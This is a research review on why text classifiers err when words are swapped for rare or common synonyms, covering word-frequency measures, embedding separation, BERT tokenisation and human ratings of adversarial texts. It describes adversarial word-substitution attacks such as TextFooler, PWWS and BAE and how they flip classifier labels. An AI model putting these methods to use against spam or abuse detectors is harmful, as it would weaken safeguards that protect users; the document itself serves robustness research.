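# Rare-word and frequent-word substitutions in text classification, and what average test scores hide

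## Word frequency, word substitution and classifier confidence

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns pieces of writing to predefined categories. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) describes the task in this way, which is the usual one. Some classifiers label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and others file news items under headings such as sport or business. Spam filters and detectors of abusive comments are everyday examples.

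Classifiers can score well on ordinary test texts and still sometimes change a correct label when one word in a sentence is replaced with a synonym. The choice of synonym seems to matter. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, report that classifiers did worse on rarer rewordings of film reviews and about as well as before on more common ones. How to interpret that finding depends on which texts are used to count word frequency and how the synonyms are chosen.

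### Classifiers and their confidence

Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2024 and comes from a few public datasets. The best known is IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also contains opinions of films, but its examples are single sentences or parts of sentences. AG News sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) describes how the dataset was built from the titles and descriptions of items in the four largest categories of a web news archive, with 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items drawn at random from each category. Lu and colleagues report that an IMDB review averages 255 words and an AG News item 43, so one changed word is a much larger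 share of a news item.

For each text, the classifier computes a raw score per category. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become 7.39 and 1, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. The category with the highest probability is the predicted label.

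In the experiments most relevant here, confidence means the probability the classifier assigns to the *true* category. A classifier that assigns 95% probability to a wrong category therefore has a confidence of at most 5%.

An example from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, shows why confidence is worth tracking alongside accuracy. Their classifier correctly labelled the SST-2 fragment "first good then bothersome" as negative, with a probability of 74.5%. When "galling" replaced "bothersome", it labelled the fragment positive with a probability of 88.7%, so its confidence in the correct label fell to 11.3%. That counts as an error, but a drop to 51% would not have changed accuracy.

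Three kinds of model recur in this work. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words (three in Lu and colleagues' version). A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the words in order and updates an internal state after each one. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are transformers, networks that compute each word's representation from all the other words in the text. Their developers pretrained them on large amounts of general writing, and researchers then fine-tune them on the reviews or news items they want to classify. The pretrained models are usually more accurate. On unaltered IMDB reviews, Mozes and colleagues measured accuracies of 86.0% for a CNN, 83.1% for an LSTM and 93.4% for RoBERTa.

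The models also differ in how they handle unfamiliar words. The CNN and LSTM look up each word in a table of vectors (lists of numbers), and a word missing from the table typically gets a shared entry for "unknown". BERT and RoBERTa use a tokeniser that keeps common words whole and cuts rare ones into subwords, so "odoriferous" might become "odor", "ifer" and "ous". No word is entirely unknown to these models, but rare words still reach them in pieces. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a grammar test for language models that controls for word frequency, lists this fragmentation among the reasons that rare words might affect a model's behaviour.

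Unless stated otherwise, the classifiers have had standard training: their developers fitted them to the original labelled examples and added no altered texts.

### How rare is a rare word?

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. Under Zipf's law, the second most frequent word in a long text occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Frequency falls even faster among rare words, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion*. The law is only a rough description. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books. One version passed their statistical test on over 40% of the books, a good result by the standards of the field.

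Most distinct words are rare, which is important for synonym substitution. In *SUBTLEX-UK*, van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) counted about 201 million words of BBC subtitles and found that some 80% of the distinct words occurred less than once per million.

The same paper introduced the Zipf scale, now a common way to express word frequency. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words. Each point is a tenfold difference in frequency, and a value of 3 means one occurrence per million words. Van Heuven and colleagues put the border between low-frequency and high-frequency words between 3 and 4.

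| Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Examples from the BBC subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | farsighted, proofread |
| 2 | 0.1 | airstream, doorkeeper |
| 3 | 1 | dumpling, insatiable |
| 4 | 10 | fantasy, muffin |
| 5 | 100 | bedroom, drive |
| 6 | 1,000 | day, great |
| 7 | 10,000 | the, and |

The Zipf scale makes large and small corpora comparable, but it does not work well for words that never occur in a corpus. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so van Heuven and colleagues add one to every count (and enlarge the corpus size slightly to match). An unseen word gets a Zipf value of 0.70 in the full subtitle corpus and 2.23 in its much smaller section for preschool children. In the 31-million-word corpus behind *Word frequency and contextual diversity measures for Singapore English*, the value is 1.50. These values depend mostly on the size of the corpus and little on the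 word itself.

A bigger difficulty is that "rare" has no meaning until one names a corpus, and there are three candidates.

The first place to count word frequency is the classifier's own training set, which both Lu and colleagues and Mozes and colleagues use. This set is small and skewed towards its subject matter. Lu and colleagues trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, or roughly five million words, so a word with a Zipf value of 3 would appear about five times. In the reviews that Mozes and colleagues used, "logistics" occurs about twice, though it is common in business news, and "clarification" occurs about three times, compared with about 166 for "explanation". "Cinematography" is presumably common in film reviews but uncommon nearly everywhere else.

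Word frequency can also be counted in the pretraining corpus. RoBERTa had almost certainly processed "logistics" many times before it was fine-tuned on film reviews, so a word that is new to the fine-tuning data can still be one the model has been trained on. The CNNs and LSTMs in these experiments also had outside information, because both research groups initialized them with GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from other text. Counts in the training set therefore understate how much information a model has about some words.

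The pretraining corpus of many large language models is secret, so researchers use a general word list instead. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, and White and Arase both use wordfreq, a free software library. (This Lu group is different from the one behind *Less is More*.) Speer's *wordfreq 1.5.1* (2016) documents seven sources for the English list, including subtitles, Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and Google Books. Speer has since stopped updating the library because machine-written text had contaminated the web, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. A general list is a sensible substitute for a secret corpus, but its word frequencies may differ from those in the corpus.

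### Where the substitutes come from

To replace a word, an experimenter needs candidates with similar meanings, and most come from three resources. WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Counter-fitted embeddings are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, so that a word's nearest neighbours can serve as substitutes. HowNet describes each sense of a word using basic units of meaning, and words that share the same units become candidates. None of the three takes the surrounding sentence into account, so a candidate may be a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. For example, "odoriferous" can be a synonym for "sweet", but not in "a sweet comedy".

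The experimenter then chooses among the candidates, either at random or by adversarial search, in which a program tries candidates on the classifier and keeps the most damaging ones. Mozes and colleagues tested both methods on RoBERTa with 2,000 IMDB reviews, replacing at most a fifth of the words in each review with synonyms from WordNet. Accuracy was 87.3% with random synonyms. It fell to 41.5% when the program chose, for each randomly selected word, the synonym that most changed the classifier's confidence in the true label. An adversarial result is therefore close to a worst case and does not measure how often an ordinary rewording would cause an error.

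Synonyms chosen at random tend to be rarer than the words they replace, because most words in running text are common while most words in a dictionary are rare. Mozes and colleagues measured this for random substitutions, using the natural logarithm of each word's training-set count (2.3 units on this scale equal one Zipf point). The replaced words averaged 7.6 and their substitutes 4.4, a drop of roughly 25-fold, even with substitutes that never occurred in the training set left out. A fair comparison of rare and common synonyms therefore has to select them deliberately by frequency.

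### The frequency of a whole text

Lu and colleagues do this with a measure that applies to an entire text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a 1-gram is a single word and a 2-gram a pair of neighbours. A text x of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. Write φ(g) for the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the classifier's training set. The n-gram frequency of the text is the average of these counts:

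Φ_n(x) = (sum of φ(g) over all n-grams g in x) / (L − n + 1)

Let x′ be the text after one or more substitutions. It is a frequency-lowering example, or n-FD ("frequency descend"), if Φ_n(x′) < Φ_n(x), and a frequency-raising example, or n-FA ("ascend"), if Φ_n(x′) > Φ_n(x). If the two are equal, it is unchanged, or n-FC ("constant"). For runs of three or four words, in an average of 97% of unchanged cases, neither the old n-gram nor the new one occurs in the training set, so both have a count of zero.

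Lu and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a sentence from a film review: "it's hard to imagine that even very small children will be impressed by this ...". Replacing "hard" with "challenging" lowers the 1-gram count from 139 to 16. The sentence has 16 words, so Φ_1 falls by 123/16, or about 7.7, and the new sentence is a 1-FD example.

Replacing "impressed" with "stunning" raises single-word frequency (Φ_1) but lowers word-pair frequency (Φ_2). "Stunning" occurs 22 times and "impressed" 6 times, so Φ_1 rises by exactly 1. In the training set, "be impressed" occurs once and "impressed by" four times, but "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur, so Φ_2, an average over 15 pairs, falls by 1/3.

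It also produces bad English, such as "will be stunning by this tired retread", which is surely part of the reason the pair counts drop to zero. A fall in Φ_1 means that the new words are rarer overall. A fall in Φ_2 can mean the same thing, or it can mean that a common word does not fit its context.

The definitions depend only on the direction of the change in frequency, so a drop of 123 occurrences and a drop of one both yield a 1-FD example. If every swap lowers the frequency, the final text is n-FD, but a text can also be n-FD if one large fall outweighs several small rises.

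The choice of a plain average also matters. In an invented example, the sentence is "this film is dull", and the training set contains "this" and "is" 100,000 times each, "movie" 50,000 times, "film" 40,000 times, "dull" 1,000 times and "soporific" 10 times. There are at least three reasonable ways to summarise the sentence's frequency: the mean count, which is Φ_1; the mean of the base-10 logarithms of the counts; and the geometric mean of the counts, which for four words is the fourth root of their product.

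| Invented sentence | Mean count (Φ_1) | Mean log count | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| this film is dull | 60,250 | 4.40 | 25,149 |
| this film is soporific | 60,002.5 | 3.90 | 7,953 |
| this movie is soporific | 62,502.5 | 3.92 | 8,409 |

Replacing "dull" with a word a hundred times rarer lowers the arithmetic mean of the word counts by 0.4% and the geometric mean by 68%. The arithmetic mean barely changes because "this" and "is" contribute 200,000 of the original total of 241,000.

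In the third sentence, "movie" has also replaced "film". The gain of 10,000 from "movie" outweighs the loss of 990 from "soporific", so the mean count is higher than for the original sentence, while the other two measures are still far below their original values. The mean log count is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the two always rank texts in the same order. *Adam's Law* uses the geometric mean, with frequencies from the general word list. A single word with a count of zero makes the geometric mean zero unless one adjusts the counts first.

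For a single swap judged by single-word counts, all three measures give the same direction. They can differ when a text contains two or more swaps. By Lu and colleagues' definition, "this movie is soporific" is a frequency-raising version of "this film is dull", even though "soporific" is the rarest word in either sentence.

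## The case that rare wording itself causes the errors

A rare synonym can preserve a sentence's meaning exactly and still cause an error. On this view, the error occurs because the training data contained too few examples of the word. A reader would take both "insipid" and "dull" as complaints about a film. But a classifier has only the numbers that training attached to each word, and those are less reliable for words that rarely appeared in training.

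If rare wording itself causes the errors, random substitutions should do harm when they make a text's wording rarer and little harm when they make it more common.

### Random substitutions in both directions

Lu and colleagues made this comparison in a paper first posted in February 2023. They used random word substitution to produce two versions of every review in the IMDB test set, one with rarer words and one with more frequent words. They then took classifiers with standard training and ran them on the originals and both altered sets.

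The predictions were less accurate on the frequency-lowering versions than on the frequency-raising ones. For the CNN, Lu and colleagues also plotted confidence in the true class. Its distribution was similar for the originals and the frequency-raising versions, and lower for the frequency-lowering versions. The pattern held whether they measured frequency by single words or by runs of two, three or four words.

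The frequency-raising versions are a useful control because they also contain substitutions. If any substitution were enough to lower a classifier's confidence, confidence should have dropped on both sets.

It is hard to tell how large the effect is, though, because the paper plots the results of this comparison without printing the accuracies. The experiment covers one dataset, and the three-way confidence plot covers one model. The experiment also reuses the same reviews for all four values of n, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

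Lu and colleagues also did not match the two versions for the size of the frequency change. Because random synonyms tend to be rare, a frequency-lowering version could easily contain several large drops in word frequency. A frequency-raising version might count as one because of a single swap of "movie" for "film", which would probably not mislead a classifier.

They did not match the versions for closeness of meaning either. This matters more for the longer n-grams, whose counts also depend on how well a word fits its context, so the versions that raise frequency may be better English. The single-word comparison is therefore the cleanest of the four.

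No direct replication on classifiers seems to have appeared since. *Adam's Law*, the nearest later work, found that large language models were less accurate on maths problems in rarer wording, but it tested a different task and a different kind of model.

### Too few training examples

Lu and colleagues' own explanation is that neural networks do not learn well from small samples. A much simpler classifier shows how that could produce the result. Suppose a linear classifier stores one weight per word and adds up the weights in a review to get a score s for "negative", while the score for "positive" stays at 0. The softmax then reduces to:

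confidence in "negative" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In an invented negative review, "dull" adds 2.0 to the score and the other words, some of them complimentary, subtract 0.5. The table shows what happens when a synonym replaces "dull".

| Word in the review | Its weight | Total score s | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| boring | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| insipid | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
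| (word deleted) | none | −0.5 | 0.38 |

"Boring" is common in the training set, and its weight is almost the same as "dull"'s. "Insipid" occurs only twice, and its weight is so small that the label flips to positive. The classifier does hardly better than if the word were missing.

The weight is small because every weight starts at zero and rises a little for each negative review that contains the word. A standard training rule adds a step size multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the classifier's current confidence in "negative". With a step size of 0.2 and an undecided classifier (p = 0.5), each review adds 0.1, so two reviews give a weight of 0.2. A weight of 2.0 would take twenty reviews at that rate, and more if the increments shrink as p rises. Repeated passes through the data would raise the weight of "insipid" further, so the example probably exaggerates the effect.

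In this account, a rare synonym does damage only when it replaces a word that pointed the classifier towards the true label. An obscure synonym for "film" would have little effect, because "film" has a weight near zero. In a negative review, replacing a misleading compliment with a rare synonym would *raise* confidence in "negative". Random rare-word substitutions lower confidence in the true label on average because most of the evidence points towards that label when a classifier is usually right.

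Crammer, Dredze and Pereira (2012), in *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification for Text Categorization*, observe that most of the informative features in language classification tasks are relatively rare. A classifier therefore often has few training examples of the words that would help it most.

A neural network gives each word a vector instead of a single weight, but rare words still get fewer updates because a word's vector receives a training signal only from batches that contain the word. Lu and colleagues trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews in batches of 32, for a total of 6,250 batches over ten passes. "The" would appear in essentially all of them, and a word found in two reviews would appear in at most 20. If the researchers kept the GloVe vectors fixed, only the rest of the network could adapt to the rare word, and it had at most 20 batches in which to do so.

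Pretraining supplies many more updates. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, work out the number for a language model that trains on 200 billion tokens (words or subwords). Let f be a token's share of the corpus, τ the number of training steps, and N the number of token positions in each batch. The expected number of updates to the token's vector is:

τ × (1 − (1 − f)^N)

A rare token gets about τ × f × N updates. With about 12.2 million training steps and 16,384 positions per batch, a token that makes up one in 120 million of the corpus gets about 1,660. The paper lists 1.66 billion updates for the most common tokens, but that is the number of times they occur. A token's vector gets at most one update per step, so the most common tokens can get no more than about 12.2 million. That is still more than 7,000 times as many as the rarest tokens get.

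Jaiswal and colleagues also found that rare tokens in a one-billion-parameter model had shorter vectors than common ones, and that the gap widened during training. But 1,660 updates is many more than 20, so a lack of updates better explains errors in a small classifier fitted to film reviews than in a modern language model.

The training algorithm may reduce the imbalance. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that plain gradient descent reduces error more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and they reproduced the problem in linear models. Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the step for each parameter, was less affected. The model had to predict these words, so the finding applies to input words only by analogy. But Lu and colleagues trained all their classifiers with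 Adam, and the CNN was still less confident on rare wording.

### Word vectors that separate by frequency

In the linear example, what the classifier learns about "dull" does not carry over to "insipid". Word vectors are supposed to fix this. If synonyms have similar vectors, a network that responds correctly to "dull" should also respond correctly to "insipid", even if "insipid" was rare in its training data.

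In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) found that the vectors of rare words are often not close to those of words with similar meanings. They examined vectors from word2vec, which computes them from the words that appear near each other in text, and from a transformer for English–German translation. They classed the most frequent 20% of each training vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare. In both models, more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and they were usually unrelated in meaning. The nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" ranked 30,938th. For the popular word "internet", "web" was the second-nearest neighbour.

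Gong and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the vectors start near the origin and training moves those of popular words more often than those of rare words. On average, the vectors of popular words moved twice as far as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin, so the two groups ended up in different regions. They also note the same separation in GloVe vectors, the kind that Lu and colleagues used in their CNN and LSTM.

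Most of the training data for a classifier built on such vectors falls in the popular region. Replacing "dull" with "boring" stays within that region, whereas replacing it with "insipid" may land somewhere the classifier has had little training. Five years before Lu and colleagues' experiment, Gong and colleagues warned that exchanging a popular word for a rare alternative, or the reverse, might change a sentence's label. Their warning covers both directions, so separation alone does not explain why frequency-raising versions did so little harm. The explanation also requires that classifiers handle the popular region better, which seems likely given the additional training data there.

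They then tried to remove the separation. They trained a second network alongside the main model to predict from a word's vector whether the word was rare, and penalised the main model whenever the prediction was correct. This pushed the vectors of rare and frequent words closer together. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose by 5.5 points on a test of rare words, compared with 3.2 and 2.6 points on two other tests.

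The gains in text classification were smaller. Accuracy rose from 90.47% to 91.73% on AG News and from 92.41% to 93.07% on IMDB. The IMDB gain amounts to about 165 more correct reviews out of 25,000. Gong and colleagues tested the classifiers on ordinary texts and did not report how they handled synonym swaps. The results fit the idea that separating words by frequency harms classification, but the extra training objective could have helped in some other way.

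Transformers also show this separation. *FRAGE* found it in a translation model, and *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that rare and frequent tokens occupied disjoint regions in a normally trained language model. The regions overlapped after the researchers changed how training updated the rare tokens.

BERT's representations seem to retain some effect of word frequency, even though they depend on context. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021), words of similar frequency in Wikipedia formed clusters. Rare words were near the origin in multilingual BERT but far from it in English BERT, so only the clustering is consistent. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) also reports that word frequency in the pretraining data distorts how similar two words' representations are.

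*Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020) reports a small experiment on how a rare word can affect a model's representation of a whole sentence. The researchers took sentences containing a rare or a common word and replaced that word with either a more general term for the same thing or a related term with a different meaning. They then checked whether the models' representations matched the original sentence with its true paraphrase. For common words, BERT succeeded in 40 of 50 cases and RoBERTa in 39. For rare words, BERT succeeded in 14 and RoBERTa in 11.

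Random guessing would probably have done better on the rare words. A likely reason is that both replacement terms were more common than the original, which led the models to treat the two sentences containing them as alike. The test used only 50 words of each kind, but the difference is far too large to be chance. However, the test measures similarity between sentences, and a classifier can get the label right without representing every word accurately.

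### Words cut into misleading pieces

BERT's tokeniser adds a problem that the CNN and LSTM do not have. *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) describes two ways BERT can get the meaning of a complex word (one built from a stem plus prefixes or suffixes). BERT can have the meaning stored if the word was common in pretraining, but otherwise it has to work the meaning out from the pieces.

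Splitting a word is not harmful in itself. BERT's tokeniser cuts "mobilize" into "mob", "ili" and "ze", which give no clue to its meaning. But the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, the main source of BERT's pretraining text, so the model had many chances to learn what the sequence means. "Templatize" does not occur there at all, so the model has to rely on the pieces "te", "mp", "lat" and "ize".

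Some of the pieces are misleading. The tokeniser splits "superbizarre" into pieces that include "superb", and it splits "overseasoned" into "overseas" and "oned". To measure the effect of such splits, Hofmann and colleagues trained BERT to classify single words. About 240,000 of these words came from Amazon reviews, and each was labelled positive or negative according to the star ratings of the reviews containing it. They compared the usual tokeniser with one that split words between stem and affix. Both used the same vocabulary of pieces, so they differed only in where they split the words.

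| Word | True class | Confidence, usual cuts | Confidence, cuts at stem and affix |
|---|---|---|---|
| applausive | positive | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| superannoying | negative | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| overseasoned | negative | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Hofmann and colleagues picked these words because the difference was extreme. Across all the Amazon test words, the better word splits raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.624 to 0.639. The labels were noisy, and people scored only 71% on a sample of the words, so there was limited room to improve.

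Broken down by frequency, the results show that the usual tokeniser did worse on words that occurred up to 500 times, but about as well or better on more frequent words. We would expect this if BERT stores the meanings of common words and has to assemble those of rare ones. The comparison is also good causal evidence, because each word and its meaning stayed the same while the way it was split changed. But each word appeared without a surrounding sentence that could have helped correct a bad guess. Many rare synonyms, such as "insipid", are also not built from a familiar stem and an affix, so splitting them better would not help.

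### Replacing rare words with common ones

*FRAGE* and the tokeniser experiment changed the model, and *BERTRAM* (2019) similarly improved BERT's accuracy by giving it better vectors for rare words. If rare words cause errors, replacing them with common synonyms should also prevent some. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Enhancing Pre-trained Language Model with Lexical Simplification*.

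Their program found words below a cut-off in a general word-frequency list and took each word's closest synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. It then replaced the word with the most frequent synonym that had the same part of speech. The full method also reduced verbs and nouns to their dictionary forms. Bao and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the altered texts from SST-2 and MR, another dataset of film reviews.

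| Text given to BERT | Accuracy on MR | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 86.4% | 92.4% |
| Fully simplified version only | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Original plus a version with random synonyms | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| Original plus a version with rare words replaced | 87.7% | 92.9% |
| Original plus the fully simplified version | 88.1% | 93.5% |

Simplified text on its own made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose when BERT received the original and simplified versions together, but some of that gain came from having a second wording of any kind. On both datasets, replacing rare words with common ones beat random synonyms by only 0.4 percentage points.

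These results are weaker than the simple version of the argument predicts. Rare words in ordinary reviews may cause few errors, because reviewers chose them to fit the sentence and the surrounding words usually convey the same sentiment. Bao and colleagues attribute the weak results to meaning lost in simplification. Their program turned "Rarely has leukemia looked so shimmering and benign" into "Rarely have cancer look so shining and gentle". BERT had labelled the original positive, and it correctly chose negative when given both versions. But "cancer" is broader than "leukemia", and "benign" does not mean "gentle" when it describes a disease.

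## The case that the substitutes change the meaning

Bad substitutes, such as "gentle" for "benign", suggest another explanation for classifiers' errors on reworded text. If the new word changes the sentence's meaning, the right label may change too, and a classifier that changes its answer may be correct. Rare words would then appear among the errors only because programs that pick bad synonyms also tend to pick obscure ones.

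*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review. The attack program TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also call the new version negative.

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

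WordNet lists a word's synonyms separately for each of its senses, but attack programs that use it generally merge the lists. Chiang and Lee (2022, revised 2023) show the problem in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with the sentence "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". For another sense, to push for something, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that merges the lists can produce "I highly urge it".

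Merging also brings in rare words, because common words often have obscure senses with obscure synonyms. One attack turned the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" into "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Bailiwick" is a synonym for "study" only in the sense of a field of knowledge. It is both rare and wrong here, so either its rarity or its meaning could cause a classifier's error on this headline. Wrong substitutes are not always rare, though. "Urge" is wrong in the film review, but is more common in everyday English than "commend".

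PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), the program that produced the peptides headline, picks the WordNet synonyms that hurt the classifier most, without checking their meaning. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG News items that PWWS had made BERT misclassify. They used software to identify each replaced word's sense in its sentence, then looked up the replacement in WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, 5,398 (20.2%) were synonyms in the right sense and 20,055 (75.4%) were synonyms only in some other sense. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word. The paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack, so the exact shares are uncertain, but about three quarters had the wrong sense by either count.

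The software also makes mistakes. If it misidentifies the sense of the original word, it will mark a good replacement as a mismatch. WordNet's distinctions can also be very fine. Chiang and Lee count "cosmos" for "world" as a mismatch, because one means everything that exists and the other the planet, yet a reader could still file the item under World. The software can also accept a bad replacement, since a synonym in the right sense can still sound unnatural, as in "I highly commend it."

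Programs that use word vectors instead of WordNet have an even worse pool to choose from. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and listed each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were not WordNet synonyms. For a headline about a private space team, the neighbours of "private" included "clandestine", "fenced" and "soldier", and those of "team" included "accoutrements" and the Spanish "grupo". Nobody rated the words outside WordNet's lists, which are short, so some of them may be usable. But "grupo" is another example of a word that is both rare and a bad fit in an English news item.

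### Why automatic checks miss bad replacements

Most attack programs filter their candidate substitutes. TextFooler requires the vectors of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 (vectors that point in the same direction score 1). But counter-fitted embeddings give each word a single vector, whatever its sense, so the similarity between "urge" and "recommend" is the same in every sentence.

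Chiang and Lee tested how well this score separates synonyms with the right sense from bad replacements, on a measure where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.980 against opposites, which counter-fitting pushes apart, but only 0.627 against synonyms with the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than chance. Raising the threshold would therefore favour "recommends" over a true synonym for "recommend".

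A second filter compares vectors for the whole sentence or for a stretch of text around the change. Most of the words stay the same, so the vectors stay similar. In Chiang and Lee's tests, right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms and opposites all lowered the similarity by about the same amount. Even when Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the cut-off at about 0.85 or lower.

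Grammar checkers cannot detect a wrong meaning, and they also miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form in 1,039 AG News texts. LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found an average of 0.97 errors per text. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers".

### What human readers thought of the replacements

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had two human judges per task rate each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues considered questions about similarity too lenient, because two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things.

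They instead showed people both passages with the differences highlighted and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful attacks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older genetic-algorithm attack averaged 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the substitutes preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the share of attacks that fooled BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. This is strong evidence that the original success rate depended on loose standards. But changed meanings may not explain all the lost successes, because strict thresholds also exclude good replacements and leave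 the program with fewer words to try.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate word pairs from four attacks on BERT on a scale from 1 to 7. For each attack, people rated 100 pairs without context and 100 with a few words of surrounding text. The table also gives the median number of times the original and replacement words occurred in the AG News training set.

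| Attack | Rating, words alone | Rating, in context | Median count, original word | Median count, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 736 | 18 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 889 | 24 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 585 | 344 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 617 | 4 |

PWWS's word pairs are rated about as highly as TextFooler's when shown on their own, but much lower when shown in a sentence, as one would expect if the substitutes match the wrong sense of the original word.

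BERT-Attack and BAE both use BERT to suggest words that fit the context, but a word can fit without meaning the same thing. BERT-Attack's replacements are fairly common and poorly rated, yet they changed BERT's label on 79% of AG News items, so a bad substitute does not need to be rare to change the label. In the other three attacks, the replacements are both poor and far rarer than the originals, which makes it easy to confuse the effect of rarity with that of poor quality.

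From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They call an attack valid only if every replacement in it would score at least 5, "somewhat agree". If a share q of replacements passes, and the replacements are independent, a text with i replacements has a q^i chance of being valid. For PWWS, q is 0.13, so a text with two replacements has a 1.7% chance. This is an extrapolation, because nobody rated the full texts. The criterion also makes an attack invalid if it has one poor replacement, even when the text's overall message is still clear.

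Later checks give mixed results. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of altered fact-checking texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack could also delete words, which probably accounts for much of the nonsense. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), 2,500 human comparisons showed no difference in quality after synonyms were substituted in answers written by language models. But this is an easier test to pass, because an answer can be just as good and still mean something slightly different.

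### A changed meaning and a changed label

Even a bad replacement may leave the correct label unchanged. "Cosmos" is a poor substitute for "world", but it does not turn international news into sport. To show that a classifier's new answer was reasonable, one has to ask people to label the altered text.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to label texts altered by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. All the altered texts had fooled the classifier. People gave 71.86% of them the original label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered texts. Because there were only two labels, people agreed with the classifier on the remaining 28% or so of altered texts. They would have mislabelled about 11% anyway, so a rough estimate is that the changed wording made the classifier's answer reasonable in about one case in six.

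That average covers large differences between attacks. People gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 74.8% of PWWS's, but only 55.4% of BAE's, which is close to chance. The texts preserved meaning much less well than labels, with participants giving them an average score of 2.11 out of 4 for meaning.

These texts had at most 50 words. In longer reviews, a single word matters less to a human reader. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that IMDB reviews altered by four attacks to fool RoBERTa kept their sentiment in 82% to 93% of cases, depending on the attack. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". RoBERTa switched to positive, while people gave the altered review the most negative rating possible. The substitution reversed the meaning of the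 phrase, but the rest of the review still made the writer's opinion obvious. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that people correctly labelled 94% of IMDB reviews altered with synonyms from the same pool as PWWS.

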